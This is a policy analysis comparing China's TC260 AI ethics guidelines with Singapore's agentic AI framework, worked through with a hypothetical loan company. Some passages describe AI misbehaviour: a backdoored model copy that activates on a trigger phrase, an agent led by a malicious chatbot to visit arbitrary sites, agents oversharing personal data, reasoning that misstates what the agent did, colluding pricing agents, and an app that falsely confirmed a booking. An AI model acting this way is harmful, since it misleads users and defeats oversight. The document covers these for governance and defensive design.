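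朱 perhaps unintentionally provides another argument by citing research at ShanghaiTech University. The research, based on hundreds of millions of job advertisements, found that AI mostly rearranges the tasks within a job. The positions under pressure were entry-level ones that pay 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month for typing up documents and routine communication. Beginners learn in these jobs. If the loan company's assistant takes over every question about missing documents, the company saves a junior salary but loses someone who might have become a loan officer in three years. It would then struggle to find people who can overrule the model.

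Liu Xiaozhong (2026), however, argues in an editorial for the business newspaper Yicai that AI mostly makes workers more productive and that the fear of replacement rests more on speculation than on evidence. Liu cites programmers, who adopted AI early and, in Liu's view, have not lost their jobs on a large scale. But hiring can decline without a noticeable drop in the size of an occupation. Such a decline affects beginners first, and the ShanghaiTech findings suggest that they are the group to watch.

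A more practical objection is that motives are hard to prove. If people didn't review refusals, the scoring model would let the loan company manage with five officers instead of eight. The company could say it wanted to give applicants faster answers, and this might be true, but three jobs would be at risk either way.

Replacing people is also sometimes a good aim. A machine that inspects a mine for gas replaces a person. The State Council's opinions encourage this kind of use, but the April clause, read literally, would discourage it.

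An assessment of the effect on jobs therefore seems more useful than a rule about purposes. The loan company could estimate which tasks will disappear, who does them now and what those people could do instead. Reviewing the model's refusals would need three people, so the same three officers could stay. The clause might still help to check how a product is sold. If a brochure promises that the software "replaces eight loan officers", its developer would find it hard to deny that this was the purpose.

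### Open-source models

TC260 encourages open access to models, tools and benchmarks, and wants the open-source ecosystem to become more secure. This is advice for the industry as a whole, and no company has to publish anything. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which helped draft the guidelines, both release models that anyone can download, so the provision suits their business. Smaller firms may also benefit.

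If the loan company ran a downloaded model on its own computers, applicants' questions would no longer go to a supplier, and the model would change only when the company changed it. Both would help with the tasks above. But the company would have to install security updates and filter harmful answers itself, and it would have no supplier to call for urgent help at night. Because someone could offer an altered copy that behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, the company should download the model from the original publisher and compare the file's checksum (a kind of fingerprint) with the published one. It should also record the version and licence.

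Shared benchmarks might help small firms more than shared models would. With a common set of test loan applications, including applicants who have pensions, irregular incomes or the same name as someone else, each lender wouldn't have to write its own. But developers could train their models on a public test, so each lender should keep a few private test cases.

### Energy use

On strain on the environment, the official interpretation gives neither a limit on energy use nor a method of measuring it.

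A small provider uses little electricity. Google (2025) estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 2,000 questions a day would take about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as a refrigerator. The loan company's assistant may use several times more or less, and an agent that calls the model fifty times for one application certainly uses more. Fixed answers to common questions and a smaller model would reduce electricity use and save money, so the company has reason to adopt them even without ethical guidelines. The advice matters far more to firms that train large models or serve millions of users.

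### What does this cost a small firm?

SESEC gives no figures for the compliance costs that the guidelines are meant to help smaller firms avoid. A rough estimate for the loan company is possible, but it requires assuming both the cost of a working day (here 800 yuan) and the number of days needed.

| Work in the first year | Days | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, default settings and design log | 10 | 8,000 |
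| Traces built into the software | 12 | 9,600 |
| Recall plan and rehearsal | 4 | 3,200 |
| Data test and deletion rules | 4 | 3,200 |
| Tests of accessibility and prices | 7 | 5,600 |
| Human route for applicants who refuse AI | 125 | 100,000 |
| Review of every automatic refusal | 750 | 600,000 |

The figure for the human route assumes that 30 applicants a day refuse AI and that an officer spends ten minutes on each. Staff would have spent three minutes on each case anyway, so the extra work is three and a half hours a day.

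The records and tests in the first five rows cost 29,600 yuan, about 4 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest pays for people's time. Companies that complain about the cost of paperwork are therefore probably objecting to a small part of the total. A company that produces only the paperwork avoids most of the cost. Having one reviewer check only the doubtful refusals would reduce the last row to 200,000 yuan.

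Large firms can more easily cover the fixed costs of following the guidelines. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, said in Nanning that the company had set up an ethics committee for its language models from the outset and invited outside experts (World Internet Conference, 2026). A lender with thirty employees can't do that, but it can ask its supplier for test results, share a tester with other small lenders, and leave out features such as agents that would need much more supervision.

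If the company can't do everything in the first year, it should start with the traces and the design log, because it can't recreate missing records of decisions later. It can still move a button or correct a price next month.

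## Using AI without depending on it

TC260 also advises people who use AI at work and at home. The official interpretation, in SESEC's translation, says in one line that they should use apps "rationally", comply with the law, protect themselves and fulfil their obligations. Jiang and Shi give more detail from the final text. Users should keep their own judgment, treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not a substitute for other people, limit how much they use it, understand what emotional services are, and avoid becoming addicted.

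The advice to comply with the law mostly protects people other than the user. Someone who clones a colleague's voice to trick her mother, or floods a former partner with generated messages, may break the law regardless of what TC260 recommends. The Civil Code protects a person's likeness and voice against forgery, and Article 10 of the labelling measures requires people who post AI-generated content online to declare it.

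The rest concerns habits that mainly affect the user. Neither Jiang and Shi nor the official interpretation gives a time limit, so "moderate" could mean ten minutes a day or three hours.

### Why a standards body advises on private habits

Overreliance and disconnection are among the six harms TC260 lists. Developers can't prevent them alone, because the same chatbot can help one person rehearse a job interview and give another a reason to stay home. Zhao reports that the growth of AI companions has raised concerns about dependence and manipulation, especially for minors and older adults.

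Advice to users also predates TC260's text. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 ethical norms already applied to individuals who use AI. In *生成式人工智能时代的使用者伦理研究*, Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu (2024) argued that the debate on generative AI had focused on companies and the state and neglected the ethics of users, who also shape the technology.

One objection is that telling users to be moderate shifts responsibility from companies to individuals. A company decides how much its chatbot flatters people and whether it messages them at midnight, so the advice can resemble a "drink responsibly" label on a bottle. The public education piece by 刘 goes further than TC260 by holding people fully responsible for what they choose to do with an AI's advice.

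A case in Legal Daily's *厘清多重责任边界补上合规使用“必修课”* (2026) shows the difficulty. On 18 May 2026, a customer in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a restaurant table. The app confirmed the booking and told the customer to mention the app's name on arrival, but it had no way of contacting the restaurant. The customer could have found this out only by phoning the restaurant, which would have made using the app pointless.

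Legal Daily describes another case, in which a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The user sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, finding that the chatbot's promise did not bind the developer and that the developer had taken reasonable care, including by warning users about errors. Users may bear the loss when a provider has met its duties.

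Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, suggest a more reasonable division. In their view, users are generally free to use AI as they like but usually have to label and check its output. Professional users whose work creates high risks have further duties, such as controlling the quality of the data they enter. On this view, a loan officer has to check an AI's summary of a bank statement more carefully than an applicant does the chat assistant's advice.

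### Does chatbot use make people lonelier?

In the best-known trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

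An early version of the paper reported some advantages for voice, but the revised version found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this could equally mean that heavy use causes loneliness or that lonely people talk to chatbots more. News reports often presented it as proof of the first. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

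Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or, as a control group, play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships. With two equal groups, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

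Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot's design more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, they altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. Over a month, participants found the conversations less appealing but showed more signs of attachment, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. This is better evidence for the objection about responsibility than the MIT and OpenAI trial provides, because the company chooses how strongly its chatbot encourages a relationship.

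Some results favour chatbots. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Therabot group by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. But the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The result is weak evidence about the effects of a commercial companion that earns money from longer conversations.

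TC260's advice not to replace people with AI has some direct support. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) had about 300 first-year university students exchange daily messages with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot, or write a short journal entry. After two weeks, messaging a fellow student had reduced loneliness, while messaging the chatbot had done no better than journaling. However, new students are surrounded by potential friends, and a housebound man of 80 may have nobody to message instead of a chatbot.

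None of these trials can rule out rare but severe harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) notes reports of delusions, emotional dependence and suicide linked to chatbots, especially after long use. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people would probably include no cases, but a service with a million users would have about a hundred.

The trials therefore don't establish how many minutes of chatbot use are safe. They give users better reason to notice what a chatbot is replacing. Using one for half an hour to practice conversation before dinner with friends is very different from skipping the dinner to use it for the same amount of time.

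### Does AI weaken people's thinking?

The evidence on learning is stronger, partly because researchers can take the AI away and give everybody the same exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, then took an exam without notes or AI. Some practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes.

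| Compared with books and notes | Score in practice | Score in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer and did not realise they had learned less. The tutoring version, which teachers had supplied with solutions and common mistakes, largely prevented this harm. But it did not improve exam results, even though pupils did far better in practice, so a school that judged it by homework scores would badly overestimate it. The experiment covered one school and a few topics, the exams came straight after practice, and GPT-4 often got the problems wrong.

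Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, because a correct answer also removes the need to think. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Some participants used the AI and still scored well, typically by asking it to explain ideas. The study was small and lasted about an hour, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

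*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, participants did worse and gave up more often when they worked on problems without it. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or accumulates over years.

AI can also improve learning. In late 2025, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi reported a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by an AI tutor solved 66.2 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped by a human tutor. However, human tutors checked every message from the AI before pupils saw it, and approved about three quarters with few or no changes.

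These studies support TC260's advice on independent judgment better than its advice on moderation. Someone who spends two hours with an AI tutor that asks questions can learn far more than someone who copies an answer in ten seconds. A trainee at the loan company could write down their own view of an application before asking the AI what is missing. An experienced officer who already knows the answer loses less by asking for a summary, although automation bias remains a risk.

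### The rules on human-like chatbots

Chinese companies now have binding duties concerning emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like chatbots on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The details below follow *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the measures by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa.

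The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research unless these involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

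If the loan company gave its chat assistant a personality and had it ask borrowers about their families every evening, the company would probably lose the customer service exemption. It would then have to assess the feature's safety before launch and send a report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. Services also need an assessment when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

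Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and must prominently remind them of it if they show signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have spent. Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the measures for dependent users, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone, and providers should build it that way. Providers must let users leave at once, without prolonging the conversation. They may not flatter users so much that they become dependent, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

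Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with reminders and optional time limits. In this mode, parents can receive alerts, block characters and restrict spending.

When a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the person to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of self-harm or suicide, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. So if a woman tells her companion chatbot that she is sending her savings to a man she has never met, the provider should do more than have the chatbot sympathize. The provider needs her contact's details beforehand, and she should choose that person carefully,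 because the provider could otherwise alert a relative she is afraid of.

The time reminder is probably the weakest of these measures. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, so most would never have seen a reminder. Someone who talked for 110 minutes four times a day might never see one either, despite more than seven hours of use. Xinhua (2026) reports that the rules require platforms to "limit excessive use", but for adults the text requires only reminders. The ban on designing for dependence targets the cause that Kirk and colleagues tested, but an inspector would need internal documents or experiments to prove a violation.

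Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. For a service with a million users, the maximum fine works out to 0.2 yuan per user. An order to stop the service would harm the provider far more. App stores must also check a service's assessment before listing the service.

Critics disagree about what else is wrong with such rules. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definitions unclear and the criterion for vulnerable groups too simple. They want providers to consider users' mental condition, which would help a severely depressed 30-year-old woman before she reaches a crisis. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to similar proposals in the United States, arguing that age checks and the idea of "online addiction" come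 from social media and fit chatbots badly. The mixed trial results partly support its doubts about addiction, but they are not an argument against responding to a suicidal user.

### The August guidelines for individual users

On 24 August 2026, TC260 published a practice guide on the safe use of AI services by individuals. It is voluntary, like the May guidelines, but more practical. The guide covers safety awareness, safe use and conduct, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from the American technology trade group USITO. It advises people to get AI services through legitimate channels and to remember that answers can be inaccurate, biased or made up.

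The January draft, which appears to be an earlier version of the same guide, contained more specific steps. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide* (2026) lists checking answers, reading privacy policies, finding out whether a service trains its models on users' data, and looking closely at requests for access to the phone. The draft's steps for users also included checking that output carries a watermark and reporting problematic content.

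Neither summary mentions emotional dependence. By contrast, Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities issued an advisory for individuals on 28 July that includes advice on keeping healthy boundaries with AI. China's clearest checks on dependence are in the chatbot measures.

| TC260's advice in May | Chatbot measures (binding on providers) | August guide for users | A possible check |
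|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in moderation | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Not in the summaries | Chat for two hours and see whether the reminder appears |
| Don't replace real relationships | No goal of replacing social contact; easy exit | Not in the summaries | Say goodbye and count the chatbot's attempts to continue |
| Keep your own judgment | Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Know the limits of answers; the draft adds checking them | Choose five answers someone relied on and ask how they checked them |
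| Use AI lawfully | No insults, defamation or incitement to crime in the output | Draft: keep the watermark and report problems | Look for the label on a published image |
| Protect yourself | Users can copy and delete their chat records | Legitimate channels; the draft adds privacy terms and permissions | Delete a conversation and see whether it is gone from the account |

The check on judgment is the least reliable, because people can claim to have checked an answer when they have only read it twice. The chatbot measures don't help much, since they exempt most educational tools and work assistants. A teacher can test pupils' independent understanding by asking them to solve a similar problem the next day without a screen. The loan company can similarly ask a trainee to assess an old application unaided.

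## Singapore's guidance of May 2026 compared

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published two AI documents for companies in the same week as TC260's guidelines. CoinGeek paired those guidelines with IMDA's *AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook*, a guide to adopting AI. The closer counterpart is version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers how to limit what AI agents do and keep people responsible for them. IMDA released it on 20 May 2026, one day after the guidelines' release in Nanning.

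### Did the two governments coordinate?

The dates alone don't prove coordination, and neither CoinGeek nor IMDA nor TC260's official interpretation mentions any. The Singapore framework is also older than the Chinese draft. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), the minister announced the first version in Davos on 22 January, nearly three months before TC260 asked for comments.

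The two governments have a regular channel for discussing AI governance. MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* records that their leaders agreed in April 2023 to hold a digital policy dialogue, and MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024) lists AI governance as a subject of the first meeting. Officials could have compared plans there, but there is no sign that they did.

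The companies involved are a more visible link. Alibaba helped draft the Chinese guidelines, and IMDA thanks Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and the payments company Ant International for supporting the framework. Such companies could have brought similar ideas to both countries without any agreement between the governments.

### The playbook

IMDA wrote the playbook with two workforce agencies, SkillsFuture Singapore and Workforce Singapore. They drew on more than 1,000 engagements with companies, according to IMDA's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*. The playbook has three steps: diagnose, match and act. A company first spends 10 to 15 minutes rating itself from 1 to 4 on five dimensions of readiness: its leaders' plans for AI, its staff's skills and attitudes, its data management and governance, its use of AI tools in daily work, and its business results so far. It then looks up the support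 available at its level and chooses its next steps.

If the loan company opened an office in Singapore with basic cloud storage and a short policy on AI use, it would be at about level 2 for data and governance. The priorities for that level include assessing the risks of each AI product before launch. The company could put the SkillsFuture Enterprise Credit towards staff training, and other programmes support job redesign and retraining. The guidance and these programmes are part of a national plan to help 10,000 companies adopt AI and make 100,000 workers fluent in it within three years.

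A high rating is weak evidence of responsible use, because companies rate themselves and IMDA tells those between two levels to choose the higher one. That may encourage beginners, but an auditor would choose the lower level. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook Developed to Guide Digital Leaders* (2026) seems to give the playbook the title of a different guide, which may make the playbook harder to find.

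### Limiting an agent before it starts

IMDA wrote the agent framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework focuses on agents built on generative AI. It would therefore cover only the version of the loan company's chat assistant that fetches bank statements and fills in applications.

The first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and limiting risks beforehand. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how independently it decides how to reach a goal). The harm from a mistake depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change records, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes become more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks, exposure to outside websites and reliance on another firm's agent.

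IMDA prefers technical barriers to instructions. An agent told not to alter the loan database might do so anyway, but it can't without write access. As a rule of thumb, an agent should have no wider permissions than the person who authorises it.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied this approach to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its AI agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection of these biweekly. For another 30 per cent, the agent finds the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

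Other companies could easily copy the method, but Dayos's ratings are debatable. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may already have read the user's emails.

### Making people accountable

The second part begins by dividing responsibility among managers, product teams, security teams and users. IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers also state who is responsible for what. People should approve an agent's work at "significant checkpoints", which cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum purchase. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If the approver can't be reached, the agent should not act.

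IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Suppose the loan company's agent handles 200 applications a day and takes 12 steps for each. Approving all 2,400 steps at 20 seconds each would take more than 13 hours. If officers approved only two steps in each application, the credit report request and the final submission, they could spend 45 seconds on each approval and finish all 400 in five hours.

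The other ten steps would go unchecked, including the one where the agent reads the applicant's income. An officer who sees only the completed form can't tell that the agent misread a bank statement. The final request for approval should therefore show the income next to the bank statement page it came from.

### The checkpoints in Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that can plan, write, test and deploy software. Tencent's cloud business developed it, and its engineers use it. The table shows how the default permissions that IMDA describes would apply to an invented task, in which an engineer at the loan company asks CodeBuddy to make the scoring model count pensions as income.

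| CodeBuddy's action | Default permission | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | No approval | Find the code that adds up income |
| Change files | Approval, valid for one session | Add pensions to the total |
| Run a command | Approval, permanent for that project or command | Run the test applications |
| Fetch a web page | Approval | Look up a bank's data format |
| Use an outside tool | Rules to allow, ask or refuse, with a trust check for each new connection | Open a database of old cases |

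Users can loosen or tighten these defaults for each project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and monitors commands for signs of tampering. For example, if an engineer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again.

The time limits are odd because only the approval for commands can be permanent, even though a command can delete a database and engineers can usually restore a changed file from an earlier version. Tencent has a reason for this, since engineers who had to approve the same test fifty times a day would soon stop reading the requests. But safety then depends on monitoring to detect a dangerous variation of an approved command. The loan company could limit permanent approval to commands that run tests.

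The plain-language explanations can also leave out the main risk. In IMDA's example, CodeBuddy proposes to back up a whole database and tells the engineer that this is "a read-only operation" that leaves the original unchanged. At the loan company, the backup would create a second copy of every applicant's bank details. An engineer thinking only about damage to the original might approve it without asking who could open the copy.

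IMDA gives no figures on how often engineers reject a request or how many harmful commands the monitoring misses, so the case offers a design to copy but no evidence that the design works.

### Technical controls and testing

In the third part, IMDA covers agents from development to daily use. Developers should build in controls, test the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, and repeat the tests, because an agent may act differently from one run to the next. The company should then release the agent gradually and monitor it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

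The most informative case is a trial by Google and three Singapore agencies of agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The testers read its logged reasoning and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had. In another test, a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances the agent did so.

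The loan company could run into the first problem quickly. An agent that reads six months of bank statements will see payments to a clinic, and it might mention them in the application. The company should test for this with invented bank statements and check the finished applications as well as the agent's reasoning, because IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

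### Users and their skills

The fourth part distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. Customers should learn at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person they can contact. The software company Workday also gives users factsheets on what its agents can't do, such as decide whom to hire or promote.

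Employees also need training, including in how agents typically fail. IMDA adds that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks from which new staff learn, so a company may later have nobody who can do the work when an agent breaks down. It recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough practice to keep them. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, but a loan company whose emergency plan relies on its officers has good reason to follow this advice.

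### What version 1.5 added

More than 60 companies commented on the January version. The largest addition to the account of risks concerns several agents working together, and Baker McKenzie (2026) also singles out such systems as the area where the guidance became clearer. IMDA describes three ways in which agents can fail together:

- **Miscoordination:** agents interpret the same request differently. One of the loan company's agents might collect documents for a personal loan while another fills in the form for a business loan.
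- **Conflict:** agents pursue incompatible goals. In IMDA's example, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, and an agent that protects revenue blocks them.
- **Collusion:** agents coordinate without any instruction to do so. Pricing agents at competing lenders could observe each other's interest rates and settle on higher ones.

Testing each agent separately would probably miss all three. However, IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how much these risks differ from those of a single agent.

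The new version also has more advice on automation bias. It advises companies to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA is right to say only that a low rate of overruling "may" indicate rubber-stamping. Other additions include a review process for changes, since a small change to one agent can disrupt others that depend on it.

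Fifteen case studies make the advice much easier to apply. IMDA wrote one of them, on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent. It advises against using unmodified OpenClaw with sensitive data or for financial transactions, which rules it out for loan applications. But most of the case studies are companies' accounts of their own products, and none gives an error rate.

### The two texts side by side

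The Chinese column below is based on SESEC's translation of the official interpretation and on Jiang and Shi's report of the final text, except where it mentions the April draft.

| | China's guidelines | Singapore's agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; penalties come from other laws | Voluntary; penalties come from other laws |
| Audience | Developers, service providers and users, including private individuals | Organisations that deploy agents |
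| Range of AI | AI applications in general | Agents built on generative AI |
| Human oversight | Judgment, supervision, intervention and correction in key processes | Four kinds of checkpoint, advice on approval requests, and ways to audit reviewers |
| Jobs | April draft: don't build applications mainly to replace workers; unclear in the final text | Keep staff able to do the work themselves; no advice against replacing them |
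| Social order | One of the six kinds of harm | No separate treatment; some attention to colluding agents and disrupted systems |
| Individual users | Use AI in moderation and don't substitute it for other people | Tell customers about the agent; train employees |

Comparing the two documents on detail is a little unfair to TC260, because its official interpretation is about two pages long and IMDA's framework is 53. The two bodies also had different aims, since TC260 set out principles for almost every use of AI and IMDA collected working methods for one kind of system. China's separate policy on agents, described in Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), is closer in subject to IMDA's framework.

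The April draft treated the replacement of workers as an ethical question, while IMDA's agent framework focuses on whether a company can still function when its agents fail. A lender that dismissed all its junior staff but regularly trained its remaining officers could follow IMDA's advice and still violate the April clause. Singapore's support for retraining is in the playbook, so a fair comparison on jobs has to include both Singapore documents.

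The framework leaves out social order because IMDA wrote it for companies that want to use agents safely, and most of them will never affect public order. Singapore's government addresses social order elsewhere, for example in a 2019 law that lets ministers order corrections to online falsehoods.

### What a company could do once for both countries

If the loan company offered its agent to applicants in both countries, it could write one risk assessment, using TC260's six harms to decide what to look for and IMDA's factors to judge how likely and serious each harm is. It could also use the same permissions list, log design, procedure for stopping the agent and test cases for reviewers. An officer's approval before the agent submits an application would count as human intervention at a key stage in China and as a checkpoint before a high-stakes action in Singapore. If the engineers used CodeBuddy,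 its permission settings would be relevant evidence in both countries.

The scoring model is not an agent, so it needs a different Singapore reference. The framework builds on a more general one for AI, which the company could use instead. IMDA published the second edition of that general framework in 2020.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act also lacks the right, found in Article 24 of the PIPL, to refuse a purely automated decision. The company could still offer applicants in both countries a decision by a loan officer, which would be simpler than running two procedures and fairer to applicants in Singapore. But following Singapore's framework does not satisfy any of China's filing, labelling or content rules, so the company would have to meet those separately.

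The company may also need two language models, because a model it can rent in Singapore may not be available for public services in China. It could reuse the test cases for the second model, but not the results. Even if the Singapore agent left clinic payments out of all 200 test applications, an agent in China that runs on another model might include them.

Logs are the hardest thing to share because, under Article 38 of the PIPL, the company would normally need a security assessment, certification or a standard contract before sending Chinese applicants' bank details to Singapore. Each office could more easily keep its own logs in the same format and send the other only totals, such as how many of the agent's proposals its officers rejected that month.

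## Checking whether the guidelines are followed

There is no official test for whether a company follows the guidelines. TC260's official interpretation, in SESEC's translation, mentions no certificate, no duty to report to an authority and no penalty. A testing firm may still sell a lender an assessment against TC260-005, but the result is only the firm's opinion, which no regulator has to accept. The tests and thresholds below are therefore suggestions, and an assessor should agree on them with the company before seeing any results.

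### Which demands can a company fail?

An assessor can test whether a company meets some of the guidelines within minutes. For example, they can check emergency intervention by telling the company to stop its model, and the right to opt out by trying to reach a person instead of the chat assistant.

Traceability and data minimisation leave records that an assessor can read. The assessor should choose which files to read, because a company that selects its own examples will select tidy ones. If 1 in 20 of the loan company's refusals had gone out without a proper review, a random sample of ten would include at least one such case only 40 per cent of the time. A random sample of 60 would include at least one 95 per cent of the time, and would take ten hours to read at ten minutes per file.

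Fairness can be measured, but the result depends on the measure used. In the loan company's trial run, the model's approval rate was 18 percentage points lower for older applicants overall, but only 5 points lower within each income band. Both figures are correct, and the official interpretation sets neither a measure nor a limit, so the assessor should report both and say which one the company had agreed to use.

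Other demands are too vague for an assessor to show that a company has broken them. Any lender can argue that its loans serve human well-being, since nearly every loan helps somebody. "Extreme caution" and "agile co-governance" have the same problem, and nobody can audit whether private users chat in moderation. If the assessor can't describe evidence that would make a company fail, they should record the demand as "not assessable", because a pass would mislead readers.

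A company can make a vague principle testable by setting its own target, but it may choose an easy one. Suppose one lender promises that fewer than 5 per cent of its borrowers will fall a month behind on payments, and 6 per cent do. Another promises fewer than 15 per cent, and 12 per cent do. The second lender kept its promise, even though its share of late borrowers is twice as high. A report on whether a company met its target should therefore give the target next to the result.

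### A checklist for the loan application

The first two rows are based on the final text as Jiang and Shi quote it. The last row is based on Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft, and the others are based on the official interpretation.

| Demand | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People intervene in key processes | In all 60 sampled refusals, an officer opened the file and wrote a reason before the letter went out | Letters that left seconds after the model produced a score |
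| People use their own judgment | Officers find at least 35 of 50 planted errors | They find 25 or fewer |
| Emergency intervention | In an unannounced test on a Sunday, the duty manager stops automatic refusals within ten minutes, and an officer decides an application without a score | Only an engineer can stop the model, or nobody answers the telephone |
| Right to opt out | Four of five test users reach a person within two minutes and get the same interest rate | The officer who takes over can see the model's score |
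| Traceability | Staff produce the model version, data and score for all 60 refusals, and a second run gives the same scores | A refusal that nobody can reconstruct |
| Data minimisation | Every kind of data has a purpose and a deletion date, and the company has kept to the dates | Old bank statements in a forgotten backup |
| No discrimination | A comparison of approval rates every quarter, with a note of what the company did about large gaps | No comparison since the launch, or a large gap that nobody investigated |
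| Attention to vulnerable groups | A blind tester completes the form with a screen reader | The tester needs a sighted relative to finish it |
| Recall of faulty decisions | Staff list everyone whom a chosen old version refused by the end of the day | Somebody has to search the letters by hand |

If the officers find between 26 and 34 of the planted errors, the assessor should repeat the test, because chance could explain a result in that range. Other signs of a failing review, such as very short reading times, can help explain a poor score.

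The assessor should not add up the rows into a score, because a company that passes eight of the nine would get 89 per cent even if it couldn't stop its model. The report should also separate breaches of the law from departures from guidance. A company that ignores a rejected applicant's refusal to accept a purely automated decision probably violates Article 24 of the PIPL, but being slow to produce a recall list is usually only a departure from guidance.

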